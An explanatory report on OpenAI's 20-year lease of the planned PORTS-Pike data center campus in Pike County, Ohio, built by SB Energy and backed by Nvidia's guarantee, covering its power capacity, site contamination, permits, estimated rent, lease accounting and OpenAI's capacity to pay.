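# OpenAI's 20-year lease of the PORTS-Pike data center campus in Ohio and Nvidia's guarantee

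## The companies, the site and the size of the project

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, a planned data center campus in Pike County, southern Ohio. Construction had not yet begun. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is to build, own and operate the campus. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, guarantees part of the value of the first leases, up to $105 billion, and becomes the site's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment. OpenAI (2026) expected the first capacity in 2028 and the end of construction in 2032, subject to infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

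The agreement consists of 17 leases, one for each planned building, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry *Hyperscale Data Center*. Nvidia's guarantee applies to the first nine.

### The companies and agencies

SB Energy began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), it turned to data centers in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a firm that builds and operates them. In June 2026 it was running about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and battery storage in California and Texas, but no data centers. It had two under construction in Texas. Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of a company filing from November, lists their computing capacity as 50 megawatts at Cosmos, for SoftBank, and 753 megawatts in Milam County, for OpenAI. PORTS-Pike would be ten times the size of the two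 combined.

In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for federal help with permits, SB Energy claimed a proven record of "developing, building, and operating gigawatt-scale data center and power generation infrastructure." But in its prospectus, the registration statement it filed on September 1 to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it had no data center capacity in operation. The prospectus is more reliable because securities law makes a company liable for what it tells investors there.

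TechRepublic's *Nvidia, SB Energy Announce Massive Ohio Data Center for OpenAI* reports that SoftBank owns a majority of SB Energy, the developer. OpenAI is a shareholder as well as a tenant. In January 2026, it and SoftBank each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026). Nvidia committed another $1.5 billion to the company in August.

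In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the capacity came into use. That agreement stalled, and at PORTS-Pike Nvidia is instead supporting OpenAI's expansion with a guarantee to OpenAI's landlord.

AEP Ohio, the local electric utility, is to build and upgrade the high-voltage lines that serve the campus. SB Energy has promised to pay for this $4.2 billion program. The Department of Energy owns the old enrichment plant and is leasing part of the land to an SB Energy affiliate. In return, SB Energy will pay for faster cleanup of the site, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The Department of Commerce ties the project to the trade agreement between the United States and Japan. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (Department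 of Energy, 2026), published on March 20, counts $33.3 billion of Japanese money toward gas plants for the campus. Financing for the plants is not yet secured.

### The former enrichment plant and the farmland around it

The Atomic Energy Commission chose the site in 1952 for its power and water, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant then enriched uranium there until 2001, first for weapons and later also for commercial reactors. Gaseous diffusion raises the share of the fissile isotope by pumping uranium in gas form through a long series of porous barriers, which takes enormous amounts of electricity.

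Much of the site's appeal comes from the large amount of power the old plant used. SB Energy told investors that the transmission lines there have spare capacity partly because the plant has shut down, and OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to run largely on AEP's existing equipment. Any further capacity needs new power plants and new lines. The Department of Energy had also been looking for tenants. Newsday (2026) reported that the plant was on a 2025 list of 16 federal sites where the department might invite technology companies to build.

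The federal site is still contaminated, and David Forster, a reporter for the public broadcaster WOUB, wrote in June that the cleanup would probably last into the next decade. He could not establish how much of the land was ready for construction (Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). The groundwater under the plant contains several plumes of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, which the Department of Energy is still treating. On November 20 the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency warned, in comments on SB Energy's permit application, that pumping groundwater nearby could draw the plumes off the federal site. Four days later the Department of Energy wrote to an affiliate of the developer that its air monitors and six of its monitoring wells now stood on land the developer had bought, and that it needed permission to keep them there.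 *Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site* (Salley, 2026) describes both documents.

The campus also includes private land, mostly farmland north and east of the plant. SB Energy announced a 10-gigawatt complex on federal land, then applied two months later, in May, for permission to build one of the same size on private land. Forster asked whether the company planned two complexes. A spokesperson said the two areas together would hold 10 gigawatts and that the company had not decided how to divide that capacity between them.

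The acreage is just as unsettled. In March, the Department of Energy described a first phase on 189 federal acres. SB Energy put the private part at about 2,700 acres in its federal notice and 1,016 acres in its state application. By November, the area in the state application had fallen below 500 acres. Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, reports that federal officials attributed a change in the project area to SB Energy's wish to avoid a cultural site, while the company cited several reasons, including a wish to keep the parcels contiguous. The smaller area does not necessarily mean a smaller campus. SB Energy told Forster that the application leaves out some of its projects and that the total is still 10 gigawatts, and a county document of November 18 (Pike County, 2026) still describes a campus of up to 17 buildings on several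 thousand acres.

### Why 10 gigawatts of generation yields 8 IT-gigawatts

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses or produces energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Reuters' *Japan's SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of about 1 million American homes per gigawatt, while Bloomberg uses 750,000. By these figures, 10 GW would supply about 7.5 to 10 million homes. New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits.

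An IT-gigawatt (IT-GW) is a billion watts available to computing equipment. A data center always needs more power than its computing equipment uses, because cooling also draws electricity, and transformers and power supplies lose some as heat. Nvidia (2026) wrote in the joint announcement that at least 10 GW of new generation "results in 8 IT-GW" of computing capacity, a ratio of 1.25 watts of generating capacity to each watt available for computing.

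The 10 GW of generation at PORTS-Pike is 25 percent more than the 8 GW for computing, which is an ordinary ratio. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 20 to 50 percent more power in total than they use for computing. Its figures for 99 sites average 30 percent, with 20.4 GW in total for 15.7 GW of computing. Nvidia did not break down the extra 2 GW at PORTS-Pike, and some of it may be reserve for times when generators are out of service. Baxtel lists an overhead of only 4 percent for the campus. If that figure is right, the campus would draw about 8.3 GW, and most of the extra 2 GW would be spare.

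Some accounts describe a 10-gigawatt data center and others an 8-gigawatt one because they use different units. SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, used both units in one paragraph of *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), which says the developer will build a "10 GW data center" and OpenAI will be the customer for 8 IT-GW.

The contracted total is exactly 8,024 MW, or 472 MW for each of the 17 buildings. The first phase, which Nvidia guarantees, consists of nine buildings totaling 4.25 IT-GW. The second phase, which Nvidia may choose to guarantee, consists of the other eight, totaling about 3.78 IT-GW (the companies' announcements round this to 3.75). A single building would use more than a third as much power for computing as the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's records.

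### Land, power and shell, and the $500 billion estimate

The leases cover what the industry calls land, power and shell: the site, its electricity supply and the finished buildings. SB Energy provides the cooling and the equipment that distributes power inside each building, while its customers provide the servers and chips. The $105 billion guarantee likewise applies to land, power and shell, not the computers.

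A data center building and its grid connection can serve for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer models within a few years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the site as long-lived infrastructure in which OpenAI can upgrade the equipment repeatedly.

Most of the money goes into the equipment. The Information reported in June that the campus could cost at least $500 billion to build at current prices for chips, labor, power and other inputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports*. That is about $62 billion per IT-gigawatt. SB Energy expects to spend far less. Its data center budget is $173 billion over roughly six years, according to Quartr, for all 8.8 IT-gigawatts it has under contract in Ohio and Texas. If the cost per gigawatt is the same at every site, about $157 billion of that is for PORTS-Pike.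 The gas plants add $33 billion and the transmission lines $4 billion, for a total just under $200 billion.

| Part of the project | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Data center buildings, with cooling and power distribution | $157 billion |
| Gas plants | $33 billion |
| Transmission lines | $4 billion |
| Remainder of the $500 billion, mainly chips and servers | $306 billion |

The split is rough because the estimates come from different months and different people, and the even spread ignores what SB Energy had already spent in Texas. The general proportion is still plausible, and it explains how a developer can plan to spend well under $200 billion on a campus that news reports price at $500 billion. The $500 billion also covers filling the buildings only once, and OpenAI would probably replace the chips several times over a 20-year lease.

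### Whether it was the largest project announced

By March, the Department of Energy was calling PORTS-Pike the world's largest AI data center (Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026)). In August, the *Wall Street Journal* described it as the largest data center project announced to date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI signs 20-year, 10-gigawatt Ohio data center lease backed by Nvidia*, but the property news service CoStar placed it "among the largest" (CoStar News' *OpenAI, SB Energy, Nvidia team up* (2026)).

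The largest operating AI data center in Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 MW for computing, less than a sixth of what OpenAI has leased in Ohio. PORTS-Pike would equal about half the computing power of all 99 sites in the database.

It is harder to say which planned project is the largest, because developers can announce any size they like. In 2025, Fermi America, a Texas company, proposed a campus with up to 11 GW of power, and Latitude Media points out that it filed to sell shares that September without a single customer. PORTS-Pike has a tenant under contract for all 17 buildings. The case for calling it the largest depends on how much OpenAI has leased, while CoStar's wording is safer for announced size.

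### From the first announcement to cleared land

The project became public in pieces, with the power plant first and the tenant last.

- February 2026: SB Energy unveiled plans for a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant, as Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026) recalls. The Trump administration presented the project as part of the trade agreement with Japan.
- March 20: Federal officials, SoftBank and AEP Ohio announced the data center campus and held a groundbreaking ceremony at the old plant.
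- May 27 and 28: SB Energy applied to the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency for permits to build on private land.
- June 10: Reuters relayed The Information's report, published the day before, that OpenAI was in talks to lease the campus and that Nvidia might back the deal.
- June 16: The Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates approvals for large projects, admitted the campus to its fast-track program (Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026)).
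- August 17: OpenAI, SB Energy and Nvidia announced the lease, the guarantee and Nvidia's investment.
- September 1: SB Energy filed its prospectus.

Construction did not start with the ceremony in March. In October SB Energy was still promising to begin clearing and grading within weeks. Satellite images taken between October 27 and November 10 show cleared land near the sites of the first two buildings but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On November 17 Forster quoted a company spokesperson as saying that grading was starting on a limited area where it would not disturb any waterway, and that construction of the first 800 MW would begin before the end of the year.

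Work that fills or disturbs streams and wetlands can't start until the Army Corps issues a permit. By late September, the change to the project area had already delayed that permit. The Permitting Council lists January 29, 2027, as the estimated date for completing the federal reviews.

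## What OpenAI's leases require it to pay

The "20-year lease" is a set of 17 leases that start as SB Energy completes the buildings between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI wrote that it will "begin paying only as completed capacity becomes available for lease."

SB Energy has not published the rent. Its estimate of future revenue implies rent of about $2.4 billion a year for each IT-gigawatt, or nearly $20 billion a year once the whole campus is open. OpenAI would also have to pay for the computers and probably for the electricity.

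### One lease for each building

Rent on each lease begins at commencement, when SB Energy hands over completed capacity. Nvidia expects the first-phase buildings to enter service between 2028 and 2030, according to its post about the deal, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. That leaves roughly 2030 to 2032 for the eight second-phase buildings. If each lease runs for 20 years from its own commencement, the first will end in 2048 and the last in 2052.

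The leases belong to 17 separate special-purpose companies, according to *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)* by the technology critic Ed Zitron. A special-purpose company exists to hold one asset or contract. This lets a developer borrow against one building at a time, and the lender normally has no claim on the other buildings.

OpenAI therefore owes rent only on the buildings that SB Energy finishes. Pike County's draft terms similarly require the developer to make annual payments only for buildings it builds.

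### Deadlines and rights to terminate

The leases set deadlines for particular steps in the work. If SB Energy misses them, OpenAI has remedies and rights to terminate, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which read the prospectus but gives no dates or amounts. In data center leases, a common remedy for delay is a period of free rent, and the tenant can often leave if the delay runs past a final deadline.

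Some of the milestones concern water connections. The planned cooling system recirculates its water, so it needs little once running, but SB Energy told investors that filling it takes "significant initial volumes of water." Without a water connection, a finished building could not cool its computers. The developer does not fully control the connection because it is still working with the Department of Energy on using the old plant's water system.

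SB Energy can also terminate a lease if the credit support that the lease requires arrives late. Credit support is a financially stronger company's promise to back the rent, and SB Energy needs it because lenders will look at who guarantees payment. Nvidia wrote that many leading AI developers are "growing faster than their balance sheets" and lack the credit standing to secure such sites alone.

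Nvidia has not promised to guarantee the second phase, which covers eight of the 17 leases and nearly half the capacity. If Nvidia declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

### What the rent covers

The rent covers the land, power and building shell, including the racks that will hold OpenAI's servers, according to Quartr. SB Energy also expects income from service level agreements, according to *SB Energy*, a profile by Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches share offerings. In such an agreement, a landlord promises a standard of service, such as keeping power and cooling working for a minimum share of the time.

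In "land, power and shell," "power" means that the site has an electricity supply. OpenAI probably pays for the electricity it uses under a separate contract. Nvidia says its guarantee supports parts of the tenant's "lease and power payments," which suggests two charges. The guarantee, which Nvidia filed with its quarterly report, refers to a lease, a power purchase agreement (a long-term contract to buy electricity) and a transmission agreement, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*.

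At an illustrative price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the full campus would cost about $4.4 billion a year. This assumes that the computers run constantly and that the campus uses a quarter more power than they do, so each IT-gigawatt would consume about 11 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Each cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $110 million to the annual bill per IT-gigawatt, or almost $900 million for the full campus.

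OpenAI may also have to pay property taxes, insurance and maintenance. SB Energy's lease in Austin, Texas, is triple-net, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the financing. This means the tenant pays those costs on top of the rent. If the Ohio leases work the same way, the taxes would add less than half a percent to the estimated rent. Pike County proposes payments in place of property tax of about $5.4 million a year for each operating building.

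### An estimate of the rent

SB Energy's backlog, its estimate of future revenue from signed contracts, was $439 billion in the prospectus. About $430 billion of that comes from data centers, according to Latitude Media, and it covers 8.8 IT-gigawatts at three campuses. Spreading the money evenly over the capacity and over 20 years gives a rough rent:

$430 billion ÷ 8.8 IT-GW ÷ 20 years = about $2.44 billion per IT-GW a year

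| Capacity in use | Estimated rent per year | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One building (472 MW) | $1.2 billion | $23 billion |
| First 800 MW | $2.0 billion | $39 billion |
| First phase (4.25 IT-GW) | $10.4 billion | $208 billion |
| Full campus (8.02 IT-GW) | $19.6 billion | $392 billion |

The row for the first 800 MW assumes that all of it goes to computing. OpenAI did not specify this, and 800 MW doesn't match a whole number of buildings, since two would use 944 MW. If 800 MW is the total supply from the grid, only about 640 MW would be left for computing at the campus's planned ratio of computing power to total power, and the rent would be closer to $1.6 billion.

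The two Texas campuses distort the average only slightly, because PORTS-Pike makes up 91 percent of the capacity. SoftBank's lease at Cosmos, in Austin, has an initial term of 15 years and a total rent of about $2.5 billion for about 50 MW, according to the prospectus as quoted in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026). That is $3.3 billion per IT-gigawatt a year, over a third more than the average, but Cosmos is too small to change the average much. If OpenAI were paying twice the average rent at the other Texas campus, in Milam County, the figure for Ohio would fall to $2.2 billion. If both Texas leases ran for 15 years at the same annual rent as in Ohio, the Ohio figure would rise to $2.5 billion.

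Rent increases matter more, because rents in long leases usually rise each year and a 20-year average therefore overstates the early payments. A real estate trust set up by the investment firm Blackstone looks for data center leases with increases of 2 to 3 percent a year, according to Sightline Climate's *Blackstone sets the standard for data center exits*. If the Ohio rents rose by 2.5 percent a year and came to the same total, OpenAI would pay about $1.9 billion per IT-gigawatt in the first year and $3.1 billion in the twentieth. Rent for the first 800 MW would start at about $1.5 billion a year.

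The timing of the backlog supports a lower starting rent. Zitron lists $1 billion, $12 billion, $30 billion and $39 billion for periods ending two, four, six and eight years out, with $357 billion after that. The five amounts add up to exactly $439 billion, so each must cover a separate period rather than being a running total, as Zitron's wording can suggest. The $39 billion for years seven and eight is therefore $19.5 billion a year. Counting from mid-2026, those years run from mid-2032 to mid-2034, when the Ohio campus should be complete or nearly so. The $19.5 billion is less than the $21.5 billion a year that the even spread would give for all three campuses, even though it also includes SB Energy's sales of solar power.

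It is less clear what SB Energy counts as data center revenue. The $430 billion may include charges for services, electricity or both, in which case the rent itself would be lower. The remaining $9 billion of the backlog is far too small to cover 20 years of power for PORTS-Pike, so payments for that power are either part of the $430 billion or will go to another company, such as the owner of the gas plants. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would account for more than a fifth of the $2.44 billion.

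SB Energy has also given OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy's shares at a set price, for becoming a tenant in Milam County. SB Energy will treat the warrants as a discount, subtracting their cost from lease revenue over the term, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). They were worth $3.6 billion when SB Energy issued them in January 2026 and $5.5 billion at the end of June. Either amount is about 1 percent of the data center backlog, so the discount barely changes the estimate.

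With typical rent increases, the rent for the full campus would probably start closer to $15 billion a year than $20 billion and later pass $20 billion. The flat figure of $2.4 billion per IT-gigawatt is still a reasonable average if the backlog is mostly rent.

### Compared with owning the buildings or renting computers

SB Energy's data center budget of $173 billion is about $19.7 billion per IT-gigawatt. At the estimated rent, OpenAI would pay that much in eight years and about two and a half times as much over the full 20-year term. When the lease ends, OpenAI would lose the use of the data center unless it had negotiated a right to stay or buy.

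The lease can also be compared to a loan. A flat rent of $2.44 billion a year for 20 years would repay the construction cost with a return of about 11 percent a year, before SB Energy's taxes and operating costs. Owning would be cheaper for OpenAI if it could raise the money at a much lower rate. But it would have to raise about $157 billion for the Ohio buildings alone, most of it before it could use them, and cover any delays and overruns. Under a lease, SB Energy and its lenders provide the financing and take on those risks.

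The budget is high compared with the cost of a typical powered shell, a building with electricity but no chips. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts that cost at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. SB Energy is also installing the cooling and the equipment inside the building, which probably explains part of the difference.

Renting computing from a cloud company differs from leasing a data center because the price also has to cover chips, servers, electricity and staff. The chips cost the most. Nvidia expects each generation of its equipment at PORTS-Pike to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. If that refers to the first phase, as the post implies, it is $35 billion to $47 billion per IT-gigawatt. Replacing the equipment every five years would then cost $7 billion to $9 billion a year per IT-gigawatt, three to four times the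 rent. To cover equipment, rent and electricity, a cloud company would have to charge roughly $10 billion to $12 billion a year per IT-gigawatt, before staff costs and profit.

When OpenAI leases an empty building, it still has to buy the chips or find someone to finance them. It avoids paying a cloud company's margin and controls when to replace the equipment, but it commits for longer. Cloud contracts usually last a few years, while these leases would outlast several generations of chips.

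### When the leases reach OpenAI's balance sheet

The US lease accounting standard, Topic 842, requires a tenant to record nearly every lease of more than a year on its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. At commencement, when the landlord makes the property available, the tenant records a liability for the future fixed rent and an asset for its right to use the building.

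The liability is smaller than the sum of the payments because the rules require OpenAI to discount future rent to its present value. For one building, the estimated rent adds up to $23 billion over 20 years. At an illustrative discount rate of 8 percent a year, the liability at commencement would be about $11 billion. The liability would not include electricity that OpenAI pays for based on use.

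Before a lease commences, a tenant generally describes it in the notes to its accounts if it is significant, but records no liability for the rent. In late 2026, OpenAI could therefore have agreed to pay about $390 billion at PORTS-Pike and show none of it as debt. The liabilities would appear on its balance sheet from 2028, as the lease on each building commences. A tenant has to record a building earlier if it controls it during construction, for example by owning the unfinished structure, but this probably does not apply here because SB Energy is to build and own the campus.

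The standard divides leases into operating leases and finance leases. Both appear on the balance sheet, and they differ mainly in how the tenant spreads the expense over time. A cloud contract may stay off the balance sheet. If the provider can freely swap one machine for another and benefits from doing so, the customer is buying a service and has no lease to record.

### How firm the commitment is

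Three cases show how far OpenAI is bound.

If a building is late, OpenAI pays no rent on it, and each month of delay costs SB Energy nearly $100 million in rent at the estimated rate. A long enough delay may let OpenAI end the lease, depending on the milestone. But OpenAI would be without the computing capacity and might have to replace it at short notice and at a higher price. Construction has already been slow at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. According to Cleanview, an Amazon campus in Indiana that began around the same time had passed 1 gigawatt by March 2026, five times the capacity in Abilene.

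All but the first 800 MW depends on new power plants. If nobody built them, OpenAI would owe about $2 billion a year, and the other $17.6 billion or so would never fall due. SB Energy has limited control over whether the plants are built. It told investors that it does not expect to own or operate the gas plants and that their permits are the responsibility of the plants' developer and owner.

It is less clear whether OpenAI would owe rent on a building that is finished but has no electricity. SB Energy is supposed to deliver power as well as the building, so OpenAI could argue that the capacity is incomplete and the rent has not started. The outcome would depend on how each lease defines commencement. The power purchase agreement could separately require minimum payments.

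The lease binds OpenAI most strongly if the company simply no longer wants the space. The tenant's termination rights, as Cape Fear Advisors describes them, depend on missed milestones, so a fall in demand for AI would not trigger them. If SB Energy delivers on time, OpenAI owes the rent for 20 years whether or not it uses the building. It could look for another company to take over the space or offer to pay to end the lease early. Nvidia's guarantee would not release OpenAI, because the guarantee applies only after specified cases of insolvency or missed payments.

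OpenAI itself may not be obliged to pay the rent. According to Renaissance Capital, it is a customer through affiliates. A parent company does not automatically owe an affiliate's rent, so if the affiliates have few assets, the landlord would have to rely on a guarantee from OpenAI itself, if there is one.

The requirement for credit support could also give OpenAI a way out of the second phase. If Nvidia declined to guarantee the leases on those eight buildings and OpenAI found no other guarantor, SB Energy could end the leases, which account for about $185 billion of the estimated rent. Whether OpenAI would then owe compensation depends on how the leases treat the lack of a guarantor. SB Energy could instead keep the leases and build without one, but it would have to persuade lenders to rely on OpenAI's credit alone.

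## Whether OpenAI can afford the campus

At full size, PORTS-Pike would cost OpenAI nearly $20 billion a year in rent, one and a half times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI can probably pay the rent if it grows even moderately, but it is less likely to be able to pay for the chips to fill the buildings and its other computing contracts as well. The chips cost three to four times as much as the rent. Rent and chips for the campus would take 15 to 19 percent of OpenAI's 2032 revenue if revenue grows as the company projects, and 61 to 76 percent if it grows much more slowly.

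### Revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI is privately held and publishes no accounts, so most of the figures come from reporters who have seen its documents or spoken to its investors.

| Year | Revenue | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | – |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $8 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | $35 billion | $45 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | $105 billion | $40 billion |
| 2030 (projection from July 2026) | $350 billion | – |

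Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. The revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 come from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The projection for 2030 comes from a company presentation described in Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

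TechSpot puts OpenAI's 2025 loss at $21 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts it at $38.5 billion, based on audited documents that the Financial Times verified. The two figures are compatible. OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion in revenue, which leaves an operating loss of $21 billion. The other $17.5 billion or so must come from non-operating items.

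In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, and its operating loss was $13.5 billion. The loss included $2.6 billion of stock-based compensation, which uses no cash, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. Excluding that compensation, the operating loss was $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter.

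OpenAI is now forecast to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion the company expected in February, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the new forecast implies about $41 billion over the other three. Most of the money goes to computing and to hardware development, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device.

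OpenAI still has a lot of cash, more than $100 billion at the end of September according to the same summary. In December, a person familiar with the company's finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion "on its balance sheet" (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). That figure comes from a single anonymous source and may include investments as well as cash.

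### The slowdown in late 2026

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarizes. Annualized revenue is the revenue from a short recent period projected over a full year. The measure has no standard definition, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

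Other evidence points to a slowdown. TickerTrends, a data company, estimates that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue grew only 1.9 percent between October 2 and November 25 (*TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, 2026). It puts that revenue at $56 billion, somewhat higher than the Journal's figure.

People inside the company partly blame GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released on November 17. Early testers disliked it, and it drew far less spending than its predecessor on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9 percent of spending there in the week to December 3. GPT-6 Astra had reached 23.9 percent at the same point after its September release, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). In response to the reports, OpenAI said that its advertising business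 is growing quickly and that annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

Two flat months barely affect the forecast for 2026. At an annual rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the last three months of the year, close to the nearly $13 billion it expects. The forecast for 2027 is much more doubtful. If revenue started the year at the same annual rate and grew by a constant percentage each month, it would have to grow by almost 12 percent a month to total $105 billion, and would end the year at an annual rate of about $190 billion. TickerTrends recorded 13.4 percent growth in the four weeks around the launch of GPT-6, one of OpenAI's best periods, and OpenAI would need to grow almost that fast every month of 2027.

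A successful new model could restart growth, as GPT-6 did in September after a slow spring and summer. But the forecast also depends on growth speeding up in 2027. Revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and about 2.7-fold in 2026, and the company expects it to triple in 2027.

### Capital raised and the delayed share sale

OpenAI has covered its losses by selling shares to private investors. In March 2026 it completed a $122 billion funding round, and that money could run out as early as 2028, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

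OpenAI's next funding round has gone less well. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and by November 6 it had secured about $11 billion. It has since given investors more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

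OpenAI filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering, which it had planned for the fall. It now aims for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes (2026), *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and the company pointed to public concern about the risks of AI. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina (2026)) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Some investors told the Financial Times that the company also doubted whether the market would reasonably price a business with such losses.

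Each explanation could be partly true. Whatever the reason, the delay leaves OpenAI less time to raise money before the first Ohio buildings open in 2028 and its costs there begin to climb. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves.

### Other computing commitments

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that its target for computing spending through 2030 was about $600 billion. In the July presentation, it put computing and infrastructure spending from 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion, though Stan cautions that the February figure may have covered a narrower category. OpenAI also estimated in 2026 that its computing agreements would cost about $750 billion, according to 杨.

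OpenAI's largest contract is with Oracle, for about $300 billion. Press reports in 2025 described it as lasting about five years from 2027, which would average $60 billion a year, three times the rent for the whole Ohio campus. In the fall of 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI. Later agreements may have changed those amounts. OpenAI also rents the 753-megawatt SB Energy site in Milam County, Texas. At the average rent estimated for SB Energy's data centers, that lease would cost about $1.8 billion a year, or $37 billion over 20 years.

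Some of these commitments are firmer than others. The Oracle contract looks firm because Oracle has already borrowed heavily to build what it promised and would have strong reason to enforce the agreement. The Milam County lease covers a site under construction. The Ohio leases bind OpenAI only as SB Energy completes each building. The stalled 10-gigawatt plan with Nvidia was the least firm.

The companies keep the clauses on minimum payments and early termination private, so outsiders can't rank the contracts more exactly. The companies have already renegotiated some plans, and a supplier that depends on OpenAI may prefer a smaller contract to suing a customer that cannot pay.

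### Why OpenAI's balance sheet shows almost no debt

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, according to The Information's *How OpenAI's Web of Business Relationships Could Complicate Its IPO* (2026). The $750 billion estimate for its computing agreements is about a thousand times those liabilities.

Both figures can be right because a company normally records a debt only after it has received something. If OpenAI borrows $10 billion, the full amount appears as debt at once because OpenAI already has the money. If it signs a contract to buy $10 billion of computing over five years, it records each month's bill as the supplier provides the computing. The remaining payments are a legal obligation, but they never appear on the balance sheet as a single debt. Leases do appear, but only from the date the landlord hands over the building.

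Oracle and SB Energy borrow the money to build data centers, and their lenders rely on payments that OpenAI has promised. Stan points out that a forecast of OpenAI's own cash burn therefore leaves out much of the debt behind its expansion.

When OpenAI files publicly to sell shares, the notes to its accounts should show investors more of the schedule.

### Two cases for 2030 and 2032

The two cases below differ only in how fast OpenAI grows.

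- Projected growth: revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030, as OpenAI told investors in July, and then grows 20 percent a year, an illustrative rate.
- Slow growth: revenue is $50 billion in 2027, no higher than its annual rate in November 2026, and then grows 20 percent a year.

The costs are based on the first phase being open for all of 2030 and the whole campus for all of 2032. Rent is the average of $2.44 billion per IT-gigawatt. Chips and related equipment cost $150 billion to $200 billion for the first phase, and the second phase costs the same per gigawatt as the first. Both equipment costs are spread over five years.

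| | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $10.4 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Rent and chips | $40–50 billion | $76–95 billion |
| Revenue with projected growth | $350 billion | $504 billion |
| Share taken by rent | 3% | 4% |
| Share taken by rent and chips | 12–14% | 15–19% |
| Revenue with slow growth | $86 billion | $124 billion |
| Share taken by rent | 12% | 16% |
| Share taken by rent and chips | 47–58% | 61–76% |

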